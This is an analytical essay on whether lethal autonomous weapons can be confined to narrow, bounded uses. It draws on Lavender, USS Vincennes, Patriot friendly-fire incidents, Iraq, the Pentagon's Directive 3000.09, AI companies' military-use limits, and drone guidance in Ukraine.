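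The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met international legal requirements. The military has not released records that would let outsiders settle the disagreement.

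If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. This would be less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's population, far below the 1 percent in the village example. Even a system that rarely makes mistakes about civilians can therefore endanger thousands of them when it searches a whole population for a small minority. The officers also said that early in the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit, and a more accurate list would not have changed it.

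A rule banning only autonomous weapons from counterinsurgency would have allowed the system the officers described, because a person approved each strike. It would therefore need a second rule on how much checking approval requires. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male adds very little to the software's assessment. An autonomous weapon would remove even that check, so the case raises concerns about both kinds of system.

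### What the exclusion would cost

Armies would probably lose less by keeping autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgency than out of interstate war. Sparrow lists jamming and the speed of air combat among the pressures towards autonomy. Insurgents have usually had little ability to jam military radio links, and a suspect asleep at home will often still be there in an hour. An operator therefore has more time to look again, ask an informant or wait until the suspect's family leaves. Jamming may become more common as armed groups acquire better electronics. An ambush can also be as fast as anything in an interstate war, but most decisions to hunt a particular person are not that urgent.

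It seems right for now to keep weapons that select people as targets out of counterinsurgency, mainly because no one has shown that a machine can identify insurgents well enough. The studies of Iraq give more reason to worry about mistakes, but by themselves they would not justify excluding a machine that made fewer of them. This reasoning does not apply to guns that shoot down rockets.

An exclusion on these grounds should be open to revision. An army could run the recognition software on patrols without connecting it to a weapon, then compare its classifications with what investigators later learned about the same people. The comparison would have to include people the patrol had dismissed as harmless, and the army would need a way to find out when everyone had been wrong. This would be slow, and villagers would have good reason not to answer investigators' questions, but the test would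 not require killing anyone.

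## Does a weapon stay in the situation it was built for?

Testing recognition software in one province would give an army only weak evidence of how the software would perform in the next province, or in the same one a year later. A context shift is a change in surroundings, enemy or mission that takes a system outside the conditions it was designed and tested for. Every proposal for narrow use depends on preventing such shifts or noticing them in time. In 2013 Arkin listed "mission creep" among the objections to autonomous weapons, but he left his answer to his other writings.

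### Writing down the limits

Engineers who build automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight, when it isn't snowing. Its designers also have to decide what it does when those conditions no longer hold. Depending on the degree of automation, the car either alerts the driver to take over or stops safely.

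Weapon designers could borrow this idea. For a drone that hunts tanks in one valley, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What the drone can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | One valley, 4 km by 10 km | Its own position, unless jamming or false signals mislead it | Whether the valley is still a battlefield |
| Time | Two hours from launch | Its clock | Whether conditions will hold for two hours |
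| Target class | One model of enemy tank | Shape and heat, with some errors | Whether only the enemy uses that model |
| Weather | No fog or snow | Visibility, roughly | Whether testers covered these conditions |
| Civilians | Nobody within 300 metres of the target | People in the open | Whether anyone is indoors or about to return |
| Kind of war | Fighting between two armies | Nothing | Whether the war has become an insurgency |

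The limits a machine can check most reliably, such as time and area, are often substitutes for the ones that matter. The commander set a two-hour limit because they expected the valley road to stay empty that long. If a bus arrives after twenty minutes, the drone is still within its time and area limits, but the commander's reason for setting them no longer holds. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that small changes in context can greatly alter the moral assessment of an attack.

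Sensors can't establish that everyone has left a town, either. An empty street may mean the residents have fled or are sheltering in their cellars. Someone has to ask the local authorities, look for smoke from chimneys, or compare the number of people who left with the number who lived there, and may still be wrong.

The comparison with cars fails in two ways. An enemy has good reason to lure a weapon out of its design domain, for example by draping netting over its vehicles to change their outline, whereas nobody gains much by doing this to a car. A car can also usually stop safely by the roadside, but a ship's gun that shuts itself down may leave the crew undefended, and a drone that stops searching still has to land or crash.

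### USS Vincennes near a busy airport

Arkin cites the Vincennes as a case of "scenario fulfillment", or seeing what one expects to see. The official investigation supports him, but it also describes much of the ship's equipment as poorly suited to its surroundings.

The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a radar and computer system that could follow many aircraft at long range. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after takeoff. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony.

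| Shortly before the missiles hit | Ship's recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which all aircraft can use | Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

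The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on his display, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying transponders near the airport. After he announced an F-14, another crew member began reporting that the plane was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own display. Investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

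The surroundings made the mistake easier. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf, covering at least half its navigable waters, and more than 1,000 airliners flew through each week. The investigators found that the Navy's tools for identifying hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. Altitude was one of the best remaining clues, since a ship was unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. But an airliner that has just taken off can't be that high, and air traffic controllers had cleared Flight 655 to only 14,000 feet.

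Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false altitude reports probably didn't determine the captain's decision to fire. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crowe was defending that decision, so he had some reason to play down the crew's errors.

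His reasoning is still a problem for Arkin's argument. An autonomous weapon whose target profile used those signs of hostility could have read the altitude correctly, without being affected by stress, and still shot down the airliner. To avoid this, its programmers would have had to give much more weight to the climb and the air route. Even the route was an unreliable guide, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes. Arkin wrote elsewhere that scenario fulfillment was only partly responsible for the disaster, which seems about right.

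### Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion

Arkin has named the American Patriot missile system as an existing autonomous weapon. Its crews can run it in semi-automatic or automatic mode, according to a 2017 report for the Washington think tank CNAS by a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

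On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the object's transponder, got no reply, and fired under their rules of engagement. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

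The official inquiries into the Tornado agreed that its transponder had failed. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also blamed both the wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles in Patriot's software and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

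FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous" mode because vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit. In air defence, "autonomous" means that a battery works without a link to its headquarters, not that the machine decides when to fire. The people who launched the missile were newly trained and had little outside information.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles over the whole campaign. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and hit at least eight. But the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the board called it a "poor match" for a month with nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

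Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. But friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets in these figures, or 18 percent, because there were so few missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2 percent. As in the earlier example of one sensor in three places, the share of attacks that hit the wrong target depended heavily on what was in front of the sensor.

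The board said that many training exercises had already shown how poorly the transponder identification system performed, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing from July 2003 reached a similar conclusion and recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, avoid working without a link to headquarters, and agree in advance on safe areas for friendly aircraft.

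Some critics thought that people could have set a much simpler limit. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that, with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane. Commanders knew that the air force was grounded, but the machine could not detect it. A rule against firing at aeroplanes wouldn't have saved the Tornado by itself, though, because the software had classified it as a missile. A safe corridor might have, since it depends on where an object is and not on how the software classifies it.

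### Recognition software and unfamiliar images

Software that learns from examples can fail even when the target and the enemy are what its designers expected. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognizing surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, but was right perhaps 25 percent of the time on data from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles.

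Simpson was more worried that the program had reported 90 percent confidence. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data. A certainty threshold, such as the one in Arkin's ethical governor, would probably have stopped few of these mistakes, because the program's confidence apparently did not fall in unfamiliar conditions. We can't tell from Simpson's account whether the program mostly missed real missiles, which would waste an army's time, or mistook other objects for them, which might lead it to attack a fuel lorry.

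More data can reduce the problem, but it is far harder for an air force to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle than for a carmaker to photograph pedestrians. Researchers therefore also train programs on artificial images made from real ones. This may teach a program to cope with a new camera angle, but the people making the images still have to think of that angle.

A narrow mission greatly reduces the number of conditions to test. Suppose a general-purpose weapon has to work from five viewing angles, in four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and ten types of terrain, which makes 600 combinations. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials without an error, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Testing every combination this way would take 180,000 trials. A weapon limited to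 one angle, one type of terrain, two kinds of weather and two of light has only four combinations, so 1,200 trials would be enough.

This is probably the best technical argument for bounded morality. But it depends on the trials resembling the battlefield, and an enemy who learned what the testers had covered could look for conditions they hadn't. The testers could also run thousands of trials without thinking to include a condition such as mud covering every vehicle.

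The Air Force test is almost five years old, and newer recognition software is very likely better, but armed forces publish few results that would show how much better it is under unfamiliar conditions. The more recent public evidence is indirect. In a US Air Force trial that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, AI planning software failed to match sensors to the weather. The software was drawing up plans rather than recognizing targets, but its error shows that software can still overlook a condition that limits the equipment it is using.

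Manufacturers also remain cautious, at least in public. In 2026 every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. One company representative said this was to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, but they are also unusually well placed to see how their software behaves at the front.

### Iraq after the invasion

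A war can change while a weapon used in it still works perfectly. American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and defeated its regular army within weeks. Baghdad fell on 9 April, and on 1 May President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations. Attacks on the occupying troops continued, but on 30 June the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, still denied that there was a guerrilla war. On 16 July the new head of Central Command, General John Abizaid, said that his troops faced a classical guerrilla-type campaign.

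If a rule had allowed autonomous weapons only in interstate war, someone would have had to decide when the permission ended. More than three months passed between the fall of Baghdad and Abizaid's statement, and a government that denies it faces an insurgency is unlikely to withdraw weapons because of one. The conflict's legal classification would not have helped them decide, since Iraq was still under occupation.

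The change was also less clear-cut than those dates suggest. Iraqi paramilitaries in civilian clothes were already attacking supply columns from pickup trucks in the first week of the invasion, so the conditions that make counterinsurgency difficult for a sensor existed while two armies were still fighting. Most of Fallujah's residents left before the American assault in November 2004, leaving parts of the city with far fewer civilians than Baghdad had during the supposedly easier invasion.

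Even a target profile that looked safe could have become dangerous. The Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best-equipped force, used Soviet-designed T-72 tanks against the 2003 invasion. In 2005 Hungary donated tanks of the same type to the new Iraqi army, which was fighting alongside the Americans. A weapon built in 2003 to destroy T-72s in Iraq would still have recognized them two years later, but its targets would have been allies. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would not have prevented this, because a friendly tank is also military by nature.

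The threat to American troops changed too. Roadside bombs caused more than 40 percent of US casualties in Iraq after 2003, according to *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009). The paper cites news reports that the United States had sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these robots had dealt with 10,000 such bombs by 2007. Armies adapt quickly when their soldiers are dying, which was welcome when the new job was defusing bombs. But the same pressure could lead commanders to use an armed robot in a city when its designers had tested it only in open country.

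### Expiry times, geographic locks and renewed approval

An expiry time switches a weapon off after a set period unless someone activates it again. With one, a tank-hunting weapon from 2003 would not still have been operating in 2005. But an expiry time can't address changes within the period or correct an assumption that was wrong from the start. Patriot's automatic procedures suited a missile barrage that never came, and restarting the system every six hours with the same settings would not have fixed that mismatch.

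Geographic locks prevent a weapon from firing outside a set area. Along with time limits, they are the easiest part of the UN draft to build into a machine. They work against a weapon that strays, but the Iranian airliner flew towards the Vincennes. A lock against firing into civilian air routes would have protected the airliner, but the routes covered at least half the Gulf, so the ship would have been unable to defend itself from an aircraft in any of them. A lock also depends on accurate navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify, and on commanders not entering a larger area when targets run out.

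Renewed approval requires more human involvement, because someone has to confirm, at set intervals or when something changes, that the weapon should continue. This is the only one of the three that could catch people returning to a town or a war becoming an insurgency, because a person can consider facts that no sensor detects. How well it works depends on what that person knows and how long they have. If one operator supervises 50 drones and each needs approval every ten minutes, the operator has 12 seconds per decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a similar problem to a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, where the driver may get the blame without ever really having had control.

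Approval also requires a working radio link. A cautiously designed weapon would stop attacking if jamming cut the link. Armies will be tempted to make it continue by default instead, because they want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep fighting without a link. Crews under attack are similarly tempted to keep their air defences running when a safeguard would stop them.

Software could help the people giving approval. After the strike on the school in Minab, some targeting experts suggested automatically comparing target databases with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This might catch a school that has been on the map for years, but it would miss families who moved into an abandoned barracks last week.

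It would be fairly easy to attach a short list of assumptions to each approval and name a person responsible for checking each one. For Patriot in 2003, the list might have included "we expect heavy missile attacks", "friendly aircraft will answer our signals" and "the battery can talk to its headquarters". Exercises had already cast doubt on the second, and the third was false for the battery that shot down the Tornado. If a check had shown that an assumption was false, crews could have switched to a slower procedure, though this would have increased the risk from any missiles that did come. The list would still omit any assumptions that nobody had noticed they were making.

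## Has the introduction of autonomous weapons been gradual?

An army is less likely to be surprised by how a weapon performs in a new mission if it has already tried the weapon in a slightly easier one. Arkin's graded introduction would have this advantage, but he never described the stages. A workable version would need stages in order of difficulty, a count of the civilians harmed or wrongly targeted at each stage, and thresholds for moving the weapon to the next stage or back to an earlier one. Without those thresholds, an army could widen a weapon's use a little every year simply because it wanted to.

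Using an armed robot where there are few civilians does little to justify using it where there are many. Suppose trained soldiers wrongly shoot 1 in every 1,000 civilians they meet, and an army wants to be 95 percent confident that its robot does no worse. Even a robot that made no mistakes would have to meet about 3,000 civilians. If it met 10 in each evacuated trench sector, the army would have to use it in 300 sectors before sending it into a village. Even then, villagers might behave quite differently from the few people who stay behind near a trench. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from trials with actors or from unarmed patrols.

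Deciding how many mistakes should lead an army to withdraw the weapon is no easier. A robot with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 will make three or more mistakes in 1,000 encounters about 8 percent of the time. An army that withdrew it after three mistakes would therefore occasionally withdraw a machine as good as its soldiers, and the machine would already have harmed three civilians by then.

### Proposals for staged use

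The 2008 report by Lin and colleagues for the US Navy comes closest to a full plan. They worried about a "first-generation problem": an army should know how dangerous a robot is to civilians before using it, but may find out only when the robot kills someone. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon used by the South African army malfunctioned and killed nine of its soldiers. Lin and colleagues expected users to find errors in robots that testers had missed, as regularly happens with ordinary software.

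They proposed testing robots first in artificial surroundings with no people, then making the tests steadily harder and adding contact with civilians only at the end. An army could deploy a robot once testing indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. Its first missions might be in "kill boxes", where fighting was heavy and civilians had presumably fled, or on guarded perimeters. They also suggested starting with robots with non-lethal weapons.

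This plan sets out a rough order of stages and a standard the weapons must meet, but it has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. It also doesn't specify how the weapons must perform in a kill box before they can be used outside it. The presumption that civilians had fled would also have been badly wrong around Kherson.

Arkin later signed a joint proposal, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), with several opponents of autonomous weapons, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories agreed that the weapons raise serious legal, moral and strategic problems but that AI could also reduce harm to noncombatants. They suggested a five-year, renewable moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could have kept using autonomous weapons against vehicles and equipment, and researchers could have kept looking for ways to protect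 civilians.

That would have created two stages, with equipment first and people later. But a moratorium of this kind ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned by then, unless states agree to renew it. If the move to the second stage depended instead on Arkin's condition about reducing civilian casualties, the prohibition would stay in place until someone produced evidence that the condition had been met.

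Certification might be a better model. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in *Technology and Society* by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, presents "meaningful human certification" in its title as an alternative to meaningful human control. Officials could use certification to introduce autonomous weapons in stages, approving a weapon for one setting and refusing it for the next.

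In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman expected weapons to become autonomous in small steps, whether or not anyone planned it. They imagined an armed scout robot helping infantry secure a town. At first it points out threats, and a person decides whether to shoot. In a later version the person can only veto an attack, and later still the robot fires by itself, asking permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. They thought the rules should develop alongside the machines, through legal reviews of each new weapon and a less secretive exchange of standards between governments. Anderson has described the alternative, a treaty ban, as an attempt to pre-empt an outcome that is still unclear.

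They did not want governments to wait and see, because designs become hard to change once engineers have settled on them. They also expected responsible states to start with simple, strict limits, such as barring the weapon from firing if it detects any person within a set distance of the target. Legal review can stop a weapon altogether, as it did in the 1990s when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers.

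Still, steps can be small without being graded. In the scout example, the person's role shrinks while the setting remains a town where fighters may be hiding among civilians. Moving from approval to veto can look like a minor software change, but it may leave the operator seconds instead of minutes to decide. If reviewers compare each version only with the previous one, they may never have to consider whether a robot should be shooting people in a town by itself. And if the rules develop from practice, the armies that adopt these weapons fastest will have the most influence on them.

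More recently, a monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) organised the subject by mission, as Arkin had: protection, terrain denial and attacks on critical targets. It is meant to help the Pentagon work out when, where and how to use autonomous weapons. A graded plan would also have to specify what each mission must demonstrate before the next begins.

### The American approval procedure

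The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the best-known official procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Besides the usual legal review, it requires three senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

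| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicles to attack | Required |
| Sentry gun that selects people by itself | Required |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or a base against missiles | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle against enemy equipment | Exempt since 2023 |
| Autonomous jammer that interferes with enemy equipment without destroying it | Exempt |
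| Missile that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Exempt |

The exemptions follow roughly the order a cautious planner would choose, since most of them cover defence against machines or leave target selection to a person. The directive calls for realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings needs a new review. This is fairly close to bounded morality, because approval for one situation does not automatically extend to another.

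But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or require officials to examine civilian harm in one setting before allowing the weapon into a harder one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when a graded plan would be under the most pressure. The directive requires two approvals at the start of a weapon's life, and officials interpret its general standards themselves.

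Changes in 2025 and 2026 mostly favoured speed. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. The White House order of 2026 then put the directive under review. Congress, by contrast, had added oversight in its defence act for 2025, which required periodic reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These changes don't prove that any weapon has skipped a test, but a smaller testing office will presumably have less time to challenge a military service that wants drones quickly.

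### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies have set their own limits, though several have loosened them. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

In early 2026, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to loosen its limits on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough, and he offered to collaborate on research. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of public opinion, treat the dispute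 as a conflict between civilian rules for AI and the state's claim to decide its own security policy.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit may rule out fairly little, because Pentagon policy does not require human control over each attack.

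Anthropic's condition is closer to Arkin's, since it depends on how well the technology works. But the company did not publish the level of performance it would require, and a limit on one company's models can't stop an army from buying another's. The limit would also have little effect on small attack drones, which generally use image-recognition programs running on cheap onboard computers for guidance. These programs are far smaller than Claude, and many firms can build them.

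### Sentry guns and the robots in Iraq

Measured in years, autonomous weapons have arrived slowly. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin regards the Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, and the Harpy as already having limited autonomy. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he wrote that at least 30 countries had or were developing systems that use force without a person directly supervising each attack. For decades, most such systems defended ships and bases or attacked radars. That record somewhat supports the claim that armies can keep to narrow uses, although the weapons were also most useful in those roles.

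The Korean border was an early test of whether autonomous weapons would be used against people. Samsung Techwin, a South Korean manufacturer, presented its SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2006, and the army tried it in the Demilitarized Zone in about 2010. Accounts conflict on whether the gun could fire without a human decision. Lin and colleagues described a gun that either a soldier or the robot could fire, while the manufacturer said it could not fire automatically at people it detected. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman still listed a lethal South Korean sentry robot among weapons that were reportedly imminent.

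A small trial in a fenced zone is a sensible first stage. However, South Korea does not appear to have published how often the gun mistook an animal or a defector for an intruder, so outsiders can't tell whether its performance influenced later decisions. The Super aEgis II, a gun turret made by another South Korean company, DoDAAM, is a more encouraging case. One of the company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then increased human control by requiring an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot, though apparently because buyers were worried rather than because the turret had failed a test.

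In 2007 the US Army sent three ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq. They were small tracked vehicles with machine guns. A soldier operated each one by remote control, so they were not autonomous. They could still have been the first stage of a gradual introduction, because engineers could have studied them under human control before adding autonomy.

The robots apparently never fired in combat. The Army kept them mostly in fixed positions, which removed much of the reason for putting a gun on tracks. In 2008 an Army official said a gun had moved when nobody intended it to, and early reports claimed the Army had withdrawn the robots. The manufacturer replied that the unintended movements had all happened before the Army certified the robots as safe in 2006, and that the three robots were still in Iraq. The Army did not field them widely.

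This was the most cautious case in the record. Engineers found faults in testing, and the Army certified the robots, sent only three, and never sent more. But the tests covered mechanical and radio safety, and because the robots never fired, there was no evidence of whether they would reduce civilian deaths. The Army had also chosen to start in a counterinsurgency, the setting Arkin thought least suitable for robots that select their own targets. Money and commanders' doubts probably limited the deployment as much as any formal approval step did.

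### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, the Turkish drone in the disputed 2021 UN report on Libya, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. The UN's panel of experts named it as an example of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" because its programming allowed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

News reports often made this sound more definite. CounterVortex's *UN chief calls for action against autonomous weapons*, for example, says the panel reported that an autonomous drone "had been used in an armed conflict". But a drone can have an autonomous mode that its operator never switches on. The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or establish that one had killed anybody while operating autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack unless an operator chose the target and gave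 the command.

The human role therefore remains unknown, and the evidence is too weak to treat Libya as the first proven case of a machine choosing whom to kill. The case is stronger evidence that controls on introducing such weapons can fail. Libya was under a UN arms embargo, and the panel considered the transfer of these drones a violation of it. If a weapon can reach a civil war despite a binding embargo, careful testing in the country that made it offers limited protection to people elsewhere.

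### Drone guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Jamming often cuts a Ukrainian or Russian drone pilot's link in the last few hundred metres before the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it even if the link fails. By the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. But if the software loses track of a tank behind a tree and locks on to the car beside it, the pilot may be unable to intervene.

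Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, well under 1 percent of the drones it acquired that year. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, more than three times the number of AI-guided drones Ukraine bought in 2024.

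This change is gradual in the sense Anderson and Waxman had in mind, with software taking over the last seconds of a drone's flight before anything else. The known reason for expanding its use, however, is that the drones hit their targets more often. Neither army has published a comparison of civilian harm from software-guided and manually piloted drones. The UN's casualty figures don't allow one either, because they group all short-range drones together, regardless of how they were guided.

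It is less clear how often drones in this war choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine is a party to the war, and although investigators can examine a captured computer to learn what its software can do, this may not show how its owners used it. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), produced by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, acknowledged that independently verified accounts of their use were limited. Russell was more confident in 2022, when he wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the weapons were already in use in some conflicts. In September 2026 Reuters mentioned alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

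Some of this disagreement is about whether terminal guidance counts as autonomous. A drone that can recognize a tank well enough to follow it already has much of what it needs to find one, so a software update could change its category. Neither army has a public rule requiring terminal guidance to achieve a specified result before engineers make that change.

### The case for speed and the case for a pause

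Ukraine has good reasons not to wait for a long series of trials. If Bondar's figures are right, an army needs about seven manually piloted drones for each hit, but only one or two with guidance. Ukraine's pilots are also in danger because the enemy hunts them. A delay might spare some civilians from faulty software, but it could also lead to the deaths of soldiers defending their country and of civilians in towns they fail to hold.

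But jamming does not by itself require a machine to select the target. Terminal guidance leaves that choice to the pilot. Both armies also use drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it won't suit every mission. But it lets a person watch until impact, and an army that can use it is less able to claim that it has no alternative to autonomy.

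Adoption by enemies is harder to answer. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre's 2018 presentation, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*). Foreign Affairs (2024) similarly argued that swarms could react so fast that commanders felt pressed to remove people from decisions. Anderson and Waxman added that an unlawful weapon, such as one that fires at anyone who is shooting, regardless of bystanders, is much easier to build than a lawful one. A responsible army might then need more autonomy to defend itself.

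This argument is convincing for fast defences against drones and missiles, but less so for weapons that pick out people. If an enemy sends robots into a town to shoot everyone carrying a rifle, an army can defend its troops by destroying the robots. Sending its own robots to shoot people carrying rifles would not make its troops safer.

Lin and colleagues did not think the dangers were close enough in 2008 to justify a pause in research. They also warned that a country that gave up autonomous weapons unilaterally would put itself at a disadvantage, and suggested that the United States might gain more influence over their spread by developing them first. They acknowledged that this last argument is flawed because every country thinks it is the responsible one.

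A pause looks more urgent now that armies are buying guidance kits by the tens of thousands. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, as saying that the time to set effective rules before widespread use was "rapidly shrinking". In August 2026 she and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The UN experts' new mandate runs to 2028, and armies could change their drones' software several more times by then.

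The public might support a pause limited to weapons that kill without human control. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI overall. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may regard it as a strategic necessity, which is similar to Work's reasoning.

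A pause on autonomous weapons that target people, with terminal guidance still allowed, would restrict Ukraine less than a general halt. It would still be hard for Ukraine to accept if Russia did not, and neither army could easily verify what software the other's drones were running. Whatever they agreed, someone would need to collect evidence for deciding what to allow next. Jamming makes this difficult too, because a drone that has lost its link can't send back video of what it hit.

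A second drone can often film what a guided drone hits. Ukrainian units already film many strikes and submit the footage to earn points for confirmed hits under a government scheme. They can exchange the points for equipment. The same footage could show how often guided drones hit the wrong target, but units would need a reason to submit videos of their mistakes.
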